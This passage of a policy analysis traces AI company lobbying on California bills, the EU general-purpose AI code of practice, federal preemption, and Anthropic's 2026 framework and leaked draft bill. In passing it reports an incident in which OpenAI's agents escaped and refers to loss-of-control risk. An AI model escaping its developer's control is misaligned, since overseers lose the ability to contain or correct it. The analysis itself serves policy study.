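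OpenAI claims more influence in this letter than in its statements on Illinois. It says SB 1119 builds on measures it had long supported, including its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act", a ballot measure it had promoted with the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The ballot measure may have supplied text for the bill, or it may have pressured legislators to write their own version before voters could decide. The letter does not show which, because it does not match any clause of the bill to the ballot measure. OpenAI credits legislators with "crafting the bill" and adds that some key provisions still need improvement.

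Nair (2026) listed SB 1119 among the bills awaiting Newsom's decision on 9 September. Neither that report nor OpenAI's letter shows whether the bill became law, so it does not belong among the enacted laws that a company's proposal demonstrably shaped.

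## The EU code of practice from first draft to final text

In Europe, AI companies had an official role in drafting the rules. Much of the American evidence comes from private talks that outsiders have had to piece together, but the EU published three drafts of its code of practice, and the drafters explained many of their changes. Readers can therefore sometimes trace an amendment back to a complaint, although the drafters usually credited "stakeholders" without naming them.

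### How the drafting worked

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, invite their providers to help draw up a code of practice. Campaigners, academics and other businesses may support the work.

Thirteen independent experts, rather than the companies, drafted the code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs, partly because they had no financial interests in the matter, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs then received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second.

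Model providers could take part in all of this and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies the workshops by calling providers the code's "main addressees", and its timetable shows a fourth round in March 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the first workshop to 23 October 2024. The first draft appeared three weeks later, so, as in Illinois, no public text predates the companies' involvement.

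The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants could not comment on any later version. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

### OpenAI's earlier lobbying on the AI Act

The code covers issues that companies had already disputed while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal reserved most of its strict rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators then considered extending those rules to general-purpose systems.

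OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022. According to TIME, which obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company also opposed an amendment that would have applied the high-risk rules to systems producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. It thought rules on labelling such content would be enough.

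The final Act largely met these two requests. It does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose, and it contains labelling rules. But it also places separate duties on every provider of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, with heavier duties for those with the most powerful models. Google and Microsoft had lobbied along similar lines, so OpenAI cannot take all the credit for the result.

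*Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, argues that negotiators severely weakened the binding duties on general-purpose AI in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. This gave companies a good reason to lobby the people drafting the code.

### What the companies asked for and what changed

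The industry's general complaint was that the code went further than the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, and Google and Microsoft made the same complaint in papers for EU governments.

Two other documents contain more specific requests. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* is an unsigned lobbying paper about the second draft, held in the German parliament's lobby register. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* discusses the third draft. It appeared on the Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also opposed California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

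The table compares their requests with the text. The second-draft details come mostly from the chairs' notes on what they changed.

| Commitment | Industry request | Second to third draft | Third draft to final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Less paperwork, no performance indicators | Toward companies: indicators and compliance reviews removed | Mostly away: yearly compliance review and some six-monthly reports restored |
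| External assessment | No mandatory third-party assessment | Toward: later start, more exemptions | Mixed: later start removed, evaluators' role narrowed |
| Systemic risks | Make discrimination optional; clarify or limit manipulation | Toward on discrimination | Partly away: companies must consider fundamental rights; manipulation stays |
| Incident reporting | None found | Stricter: records kept for three years instead of one | Mostly stricter: records kept for five years |
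| Public disclosure | Less of it | Toward: only where necessary | Toward: summaries are enough |
| Whistleblower protection | None found | Reference to EU law replaced by a short promise | Weaker: promise becomes an example of good practice |

### Safety frameworks

The first draft already required providers of the most powerful models to have a safety framework and to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The later debate was about how much checking and reporting should accompany these requirements.

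The second draft would have required companies to assess whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. The chairs wrote that many stakeholders, "in particular providers", thought this would create too much paperwork. In the third draft, the chairs removed the compliance review and a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models. They also removed the performance indicators, which, according to the earlier unsigned paper, would create perverse incentives. The removal of the compliance review is unusually good evidence of company influence, because the chairs attributed the complaint mainly to providers and gave it as their reason for the change.

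The final text, released in July, restored much of what the companies had removed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a review at least every 12 months that covers any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, also shows a new rule that companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless a model has not changed, a better one is less than a month away, or the model is about as safe as an earlier one.

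According to the unsigned paper, six-monthly reports would keep "essential personnel away from core business". Companies did keep one gain in the final text, which does not require them to send the yearly review to the AI Office. The third draft would have required them to send it their adequacy assessments.

### External assessment

The unsigned paper objected that mandatory third-party risk assessments "contradict the AI Act's risk-based approach" and might expose intellectual property. The Disruptive Competition Project added that legislators had already rejected such assessments when negotiating the Act.

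This objection has some basis. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but its preamble mentions independent testing only as an alternative to internal testing. But the code is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss's *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes an official assurance that the code creates no new obligations. A company that dislikes external testing can refuse to sign and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

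The chairs kept the requirement but made it easier to meet. Stakeholders doubted there were enough qualified evaluators, so the third draft delayed the requirement until November 2025. It also let companies reject an evaluator who would not protect confidential information, even if they could find no one else.

The final text has no such delay, but it gives outsiders a narrower role. They would have assessed a model's systemic risks under the third draft, but now they only have to evaluate the model. For example, an outside laboratory might measure how much a model helps novices with a biology task and leave the company to judge how likely an attack is.

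A company can skip external evaluation if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searches properly and finds no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Even with these exceptions, the code goes further than the American laws, none of which requires outsiders to test the model itself.

### The list of risks

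The second draft divided risks into those that every company had to assess and others that companies should consider but did not have to assess. Google and Microsoft asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional group, and the chairs moved it in the third draft. The companies' papers used identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which concluded that the two had coordinated their positions. They may have coordinated directly, or both may have copied a trade association's text.

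The chairs, however, said they wanted the list to cover risks specific to the most advanced models, and that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they removed. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports the first reason, because it refers to the most advanced capabilities, whereas a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants. The chairs might have made the change even if the companies had not asked for it.

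Campaigners and eight current and former members of the European Parliament objected to the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. The final text partly addresses their objections. When companies list the systemic risks their model might pose, they must now draw on examples that include discrimination and threats to privacy, but they can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of their model.

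Every signatory must still assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Disruptive Competition Project had argued that companies could not reasonably assess a model for manipulation unless the code tied that risk to the model's advanced capabilities. The chairs kept manipulation on the list but rewrote its definition to focus on large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. They also deleted a passage that would have presumed a risk of manipulation unless a company could rule it out beyond reasonable doubt. The industry got a clearer and probably narrower definition, but it still has to assess a risk that most companies' own frameworks did not cover.

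### Incident reporting

Incident reporting caused much less disagreement. Neither the unsigned paper nor the trade association's post mentions it, and the chairs reported broad agreement that it was important. Stakeholders mainly wanted clearer deadlines, so the chairs adapted the Act's existing rules for high-risk AI.

Under the final text, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The third draft had applied the ten-day deadline to any grave physical harm, so severe injuries now fall under the 15-day rule. Stakeholders also asked for records to be kept longer, and the chairs extended the period twice.

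Unlike the rules in California and New York, the five-day rule covers the theft of model weights even if nobody has come to harm.

### Public disclosure

The code's publication requirements moved closer to the companies' position twice. The second draft required companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and model reports. The unsigned paper called the draft's transparency rules "excessive" and warned of security risks. In the third draft, the chairs limited publication to cases where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and said they did so to match the Act more closely.

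The final text keeps this condition and asks only for summaries. It also gives companies more freedom to withhold commercial information. The third draft let them remove it only if publishing it would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society, whereas the final text lets them protect "sensitive commercial information".

The chairs had noted that companies already commonly published these documents, so on this point the code requires less than many companies did voluntarily. It also requires less than SB 53, which does not accept a summary of the framework. The AI Office gets much more than the public does. Companies must give it their unredacted frameworks and their full model reports, and they can redact the reports only where national security law requires it.

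### Whistleblower protection

The second draft summarised the EU's directive on whistleblowers. Some stakeholders worried that a summary might conflict with the directive, while campaigners and smaller companies wanted the code to refer to it. The chairs moved the reference into the background material and added a short commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The commitment would have helped people at companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the directive does not cover.

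In the final text, this commitment became one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture". Others include anonymous staff surveys and suitable incentives, and a company does not have to adopt all seven. No company is known to have asked for the change in a published paper. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wrote that legal protection for whistleblowers still had gaps, and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel.

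### How the code changed existing practice

The code takes its basic method from the companies' own safety frameworks. Companies define risk tiers, match safeguards to them, test their models and decide whether to release them. The report that a signatory must send to the AI Office resembles an extended system card. It must also describe how the company wants the model to behave, as OpenAI already did in its published Model Spec. In the third draft, the chairs cited the Seoul commitments to support requiring companies to disclose whether outsiders influence their release decisions.

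The code adds requirements to most of these practices.

| Existing practice | What the final code adds |
|---|---|
| Setting capability thresholds | At least one tier the model has not reached, a safety margin, and an estimate of when future models will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| Deciding whether to release a model | A commitment to proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
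| Publishing a system card | A fuller report to the AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant test |
| Using some outside evaluators | Evaluation by outsiders unless an exemption applies; at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests |
| Revising the framework | A changelog explaining how and why it changed |

The changelog rule resembles what Zhu recommended for California, and may be why Anthropic's compliance framework promises a changelog.

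The code often requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and a change to the definition of that term could matter more than any single rule. The third draft defined it partly by industry consensus, which might have let companies set their own standard by agreeing with one another. The final text defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, meaning beyond the best methods that providers generally accept. Where the rule applies, a company cannot defend a weak test simply by saying that its competitors use it.

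AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the code will push companies toward safer practices. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the American laws, but a signatory must justify them to the AI Office.

### The investigation into lobbying

In April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published an investigation into the drafting. They interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones from Google and Microsoft. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had successfully lobbied for a much weaker code.

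There is strong evidence that AI providers had better access to the drafting process than other participants. The reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops included fifteen American ones, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants voted on which ones the organisers should answer. During meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only respond with emojis. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

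Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but Google's account omitted the developers' separate meetings.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings. The Commission could more plausibly have argued that providers needed extra meetings because they would have to carry out the rules.

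The investigation is less convincing on how much the companies' access changed the text. It shows that the third draft included several changes the companies had asked for, but there was other pressure in the same direction. The Commission had promised to cut regulation, and the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code. The investigators also could not consider the final text, in which the chairs reversed some of the concessions.

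Access may have become even less equal after April. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a former Commission director and Amin Oueslati worked on EU policy at The Future Society, a think tank, so they were well placed to hear about this. But their article is an opinion piece and cites no documents for the claim. If they were right, the access did not stop the chairs from restoring the compliance reviews and six-monthly reports, but it may have helped the companies obtain the late changes on publication and whistleblowers.

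### The complaint about consultants

The investigators also looked at the consortium the Commission had hired to support the AI Office. It consisted of the consulting firms Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services and works with several model providers. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

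According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising comments gave them some chance to influence which objections the chairs noticed, but nobody has shown that they used it to favour their clients. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

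In May 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera and relied on the EU's rule against hiring contractors with conflicting interests. The Ombudsman had warned the Commission about similar contracts in 2020. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman upheld the new complaint.

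### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI, and OpenAI, which had wanted California to accept the code in place of state rules. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

Companies had considerable bargaining power before they signed, because a code without the main developers would have looked like a failure. One civil society representative told the investigators that officials wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Meta used this power openly. Its chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that it would not sign without significant changes, and in July it refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code's over-reach would "throttle" the development of advanced AI in Europe,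 according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

Nemitz and Oueslati describe Meta as having decided against signing in February, five months before the text was final, so its refusal is only limited evidence that the concessions in the final text did not go far enough for the company. Google signed despite similar complaints. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code risked slowing AI in Europe.

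The Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, which gives even companies that dislike the code a practical reason to sign. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and show separately how they do so.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so external testing and incident reports were evidently not its main obstacle to signing. It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Copyright had been the most bitterly contested part of the code, and the third draft replaced several firm duties in that part with requirements to make "reasonable efforts".

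## Federal preemption and the bills companies wrote for Congress

Congress could override much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Preemption allows a higher level of government to bar a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. Developers have been asking for it since 2025, on very different conditions, but none had obtained it by early December 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described federal AI legislation as largely stalled, with Democrats due to take over both chambers in January. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

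### The first preemption requests

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration to support federal preemption. OpenAI proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. That August, Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to accept a similar exchange.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to take their place. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June and urged Congress to write transparency rules instead. Amodei did not oppose every form of preemption. *In 10 years, all bets are off*, another account of the essay, notes that the federal standard he wanted could have superseded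 state laws.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on state AI laws. Anthropic published its transparency proposal six days later. If the freeze had survived, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for a legislative proposal on preemption. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois later enacted AI laws.

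Amodei described Anthropic's part in these fights in a post on X in early December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. He wrote that the company had spent 2025 and 2026 mostly on defence, resisting several attempts at preemption and funding opponents of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that OpenAI's president helped finance. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits the company's public position since June 2025. The AI industry therefore did not make a single, shared request to Congress on preemption.

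### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

The most serious federal bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that she was persuaded by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking ability.

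The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released in June 2026, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with their safety plans, and give the auditors full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could have cost a company $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The draft gave CAISI, the federal testing body that OpenAI had wanted California to rely on, oversight and $300 million over three years.

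The audits in the draft Great American AI Act probably came from Illinois's SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed that bill, and that it greatly expanded the audits, the bill's main distinguishing feature. The draft's sponsors also wanted to displace the state laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the preemption clause could reach all three frontier developer laws.

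Supporters of AI regulation disagreed about whether this was a good trade. A section-by-section review on the forum LessWrong, *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, called the bill the best-drafted federal AI legislation to date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, agreed that its safety framework was the best yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made the bill, as written, worse than no bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it.

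In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the bill requires outside evaluators to meet standards and obtain licences. It would preempt state laws that govern frontier AI, including the three discussed here, but not child-safety laws.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

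OpenAI published a proposal on the democratic governance of frontier AI in June 2026, a month before Lehane urged states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, within a week of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, so neither can have drawn much on the other's published text. The framework goes well beyond the company's 2025 proposal. Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a risk report complete enough for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with full access to the company. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

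The largest change from 2025 was that Anthropic now wanted governments to be able to stop a model. Under the framework's main suggestion, a government agency could act in four situations:

- a developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

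The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, Anthropic wrote, legislators could require the agency to go to court, or confine it to those four grounds so that it could not act on its own opinion of the risk. Anthropic did not choose among these options and said policymakers could mix and match them.

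In the post accompanying its framework, Anthropic called for "surgical" preemption. It proposed that Congress override state law only if the federal regime met or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law would displace only state rules on specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks, evaluator licensing and closely related reporting, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

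### Borrowing from statutes

Anthropic's June framework takes several terms from laws the company had lobbied on. In a footnote, Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with the one in California's SB 53. The table compares the company's two proposals with the California law, which came between them.

| Provision | Anthropic, July 2025 | SB 53 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
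| Revenue threshold | About $100 million, as an example | $500 million | $500 million, from AI |
| Alternative spending threshold | About $1 billion, as an example | None | $1 billion on AI research and development |
| Training operations | Left open | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Catastrophic risk | No numerical test | More than 50 people or $1 billion | SB 53's definition |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days |
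| Theft of model weights | No reporting duty | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Responsible officer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Certification of compliance | Before each release | No | Every year |
| Right to cure | 30 days | No | No |

California's legislators took the revenue test from Anthropic and raised the figure, and a year later Anthropic proposed the higher figure as its own. Someone who compared a future federal law with the June framework alone might therefore credit Anthropic with a figure it had taken from California's legislators.

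Anthropic's proposal uses California's reporting deadline, the slowest of the three state rules. By June 2026, New York had enacted a 72-hour deadline and the Illinois legislature had passed one. The proposal also leaves out the 24-hour warning that all three states' measures require. But it would make developers report any theft of model weights and would protect contractors from retaliation, both of which California's legislators had cut from SB 53.

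The lower computing threshold matches the EU code's. By the CSIS count, it would cover about eighteen models instead of three, before the financial tests excluded any. The spending test could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence even if it had no revenue. The company proposing these tests was therefore asking for broader coverage than the states had enacted. Its proposal also brought back the named officer and the certificate of compliance, but not the right to cure.

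### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic then turned part of the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic’s Advanced AI Framework".

The bill would have let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To do so, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court, and no other agency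 or official could have suspended a model.

Under the court procedure Hashim describes, Commerce would have had to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Developers would have had to use independent evaluators, who would have registered with Commerce but could have certified their own qualifications. A developer could have paid its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, which is also the rule in Illinois. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to tell Commerce.

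| Question | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| How evaluators qualify | Government develops standards and explores licensing | They certify themselves |
| How to stop developers choosing lenient evaluators | Official ratings, random assignment, pooled funding | Fee cannot depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Any of four failures or findings | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
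| Evaluator's finding of serious risk | Can justify action by itself | Commerce must still prove its own case |
| Who orders the block | Left open: an agency or a court | A federal court only |
| State laws | Preempted only by a federal regime at least as strong as the framework | Disclosure, evaluation and incident-reporting rules preempted |

Under the June framework, an evaluator's finding that a model could reliably guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus could have been enough to justify a ban on further releases, even if nobody knew of anyone planning to make such a virus. The October draft would have required Commerce to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, which is hard to show before an attacker appears.

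The draft also combined two of the June safeguards oddly. In June, Anthropic had suggested that the agency might rely only on specified failures and findings, including an evaluator's, so that officials could not act on their own opinion of a model. The October draft required officials to form an opinion and prove it in court, where the evaluator's finding carried no special weight. This protects the developer from both the officials' opinion and the evaluator's finding.

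### The objections

Most of the criticism came from people who wanted stronger AI laws. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker, mainly because evaluators needed no licence and the government would find it much harder to block a model. The two bills were mostly similar on preemption, but Anthropic's was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

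Charlie Bullock objected that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had described the same problem four months earlier, calling it "evaluator shopping," and had proposed remedies, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the omission.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The imbalance may be smaller than it looks, because Commerce could bring a case only if it alleged a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, and a judge would have that in mind. Still, only the developer's lawyers would have had a statutory list of harms to argue from.

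Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. This charge is serious because Anthropic was presenting the bill as a way to give the government authority, and it depends on what the draft took away. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the bill did not replace the government's other national security powers or export controls. That answers part of the objection, but not the part about states, whose courts and legislatures have no such powers.

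Besides the blocking rules, Hashim objected mainly to the draft's rigidity. It would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and with the state laws gone, only Congress could have tightened the rules. But he thought its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than FRONTIER's.

The timing added to the anger. Obernolte and Trahan had drafted their bill before the summer's incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, so critics expected anything written afterwards to be tougher.

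### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered the critics the weekend after the leak, in a statement that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He promised to revise the preemption language to match the June framework and to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. The concession on evaluators was bigger than he implied, because the June framework had named their licensing as something Congress might take over.

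He was less definite about the rest. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for the government to block a model, but accepted that it should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

The numbers do come from California, where SB 53 uses them to help define the risks that a company must write about in its framework and, in some cases, report to the state. A high threshold there means that some smaller dangers go undescribed. Anthropic's draft used the same numbers to decide when the government could stop a model, so Commerce could not have blocked one that it expected to kill 40 people. SB 53 also covers more kinds of weapon than the draft and, unlike the draft, does not require a risk to be imminent. Mowshowitz says the thresholds were always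 a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher.

In his December post, Amodei went further than Cimino. He wrote that presenting the text as what looked like a complete bill had been a mistake, that its preemption clause was too broad, and that he took responsibility for both. He had not read the draft, because it was never a major effort to pass a law. He described it as a quick response to congressional offices that wanted to see the framework in legislative form. The company had made a stronger claim in October, when it told Bloomberg that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

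By then Anthropic's position had changed again. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation: internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next, and power to delay or block releases on safety grounds. In his December post, he promised that Anthropic would support these and would want federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside the company. No revised bill had appeared by early December, and Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft another or offer members of Congress something less formal.

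### The case for narrow powers

One respectable argument for making the government go to court is that a power to block models could easily become a way to punish companies the president dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Amodei wrote that parts of the government had been considerably hostile to the company, partly because it had lobbied for regulation. Hashim thinks the draft was bad, but he also explains it as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted.

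Amodei argues that court review does more than protect companies. He says an agency with unlimited discretion never has to follow a disciplined procedure and may approve more than it should, while an agency that must justify itself to a judge has to be more rigorous and is often stricter in practice. He gave no example. The mechanism is plausible, since an agency free to block any model for any reason is also free to approve a model from a company it likes. The argument supports making officials give reasons that a court can review, but it does not justify having the judge give no weight to an independent evaluator or requiring the danger to be imminent.

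Cimino compared the proposed procedure to the emergency powers in workplace safety and chemical laws. Mowshowitz replied that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He added that even under the workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks they already do this, citing the treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5, but in a damaging and improvised way. In his view, a formal procedure with quick access to the courts would be better.

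Anthropic had already published a design that would largely address both concerns. Its June framework suggested that, when a catastrophe was imminent, an agency might impose a temporary remedy that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. A politically motivated order would then last only days or weeks, and a dangerous model would be offline while the judge decided.

### What the leaked text revealed

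Anthropic and its critics could all have agreed with the statement in the company's June post that the government "should be able to block or deter" dangerous deployments. They disagreed only when someone had to specify who must prove what, to whom, and what happens in the meantime. Published principles can leave those questions open, as the June framework deliberately did, but a bill has to answer them.

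This is a problem for studies that count how many of a company's requests a law meets. If Congress had enacted the October draft, a researcher comparing it with the June framework would have counted independent evaluation, incident reporting and a power to block models as requests met, and might have concluded that a company that wanted strict rules had succeeded. The researcher could also have counted FRONTIER's licensed evaluators as meeting the request for independent evaluation.

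The draft is weaker evidence of what Anthropic wanted. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not also constrain regulation, so the company may have been offering terms it thought they would accept. Anthropic's chief executive had not read the text. Mowshowitz replies that even an opening offer shows what a company would be willing to accept, and the leaked draft is hard to dismiss as evidence of that.

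Anthropic's draft will be more useful as evidence of influence if Congress legislates in 2027. The draft has a court decide "without deference" to evaluators, and it includes a duty to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. Both provisions are distinctive enough that finding either in a federal bill would suggest the bill drew on Anthropic's draft. The 50-person threshold would not be evidence of this, since anyone could have copied it from California.

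Researchers have no comparable text for SB 53. In his December post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had produced an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener later had to compromise to keep at least one other large developer neutral. This is the company's most direct claim to have influenced SB 53's text. Amodei did not identify the draft. He may have meant the July 2025 proposal, although it was weaker than SB 53 on incidents and whistleblowers, or a private document that nobody has leaked.

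## Interviews and comparative studies of company influence

Outsiders rarely see private drafts like the one Amodei described, so researchers have looked for company influence in other ways. Some have interviewed people who work on AI policy, while others have analysed companies' comments to governments or compared many bills. These studies are broader than the history of a single law, but none measures how much a company changed SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

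### The 2024 interviews

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* in January and February 2024, just as Wiener was introducing SB 1047. They interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and researchers, people at American advocacy groups and think tanks, and a few European and British experts. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

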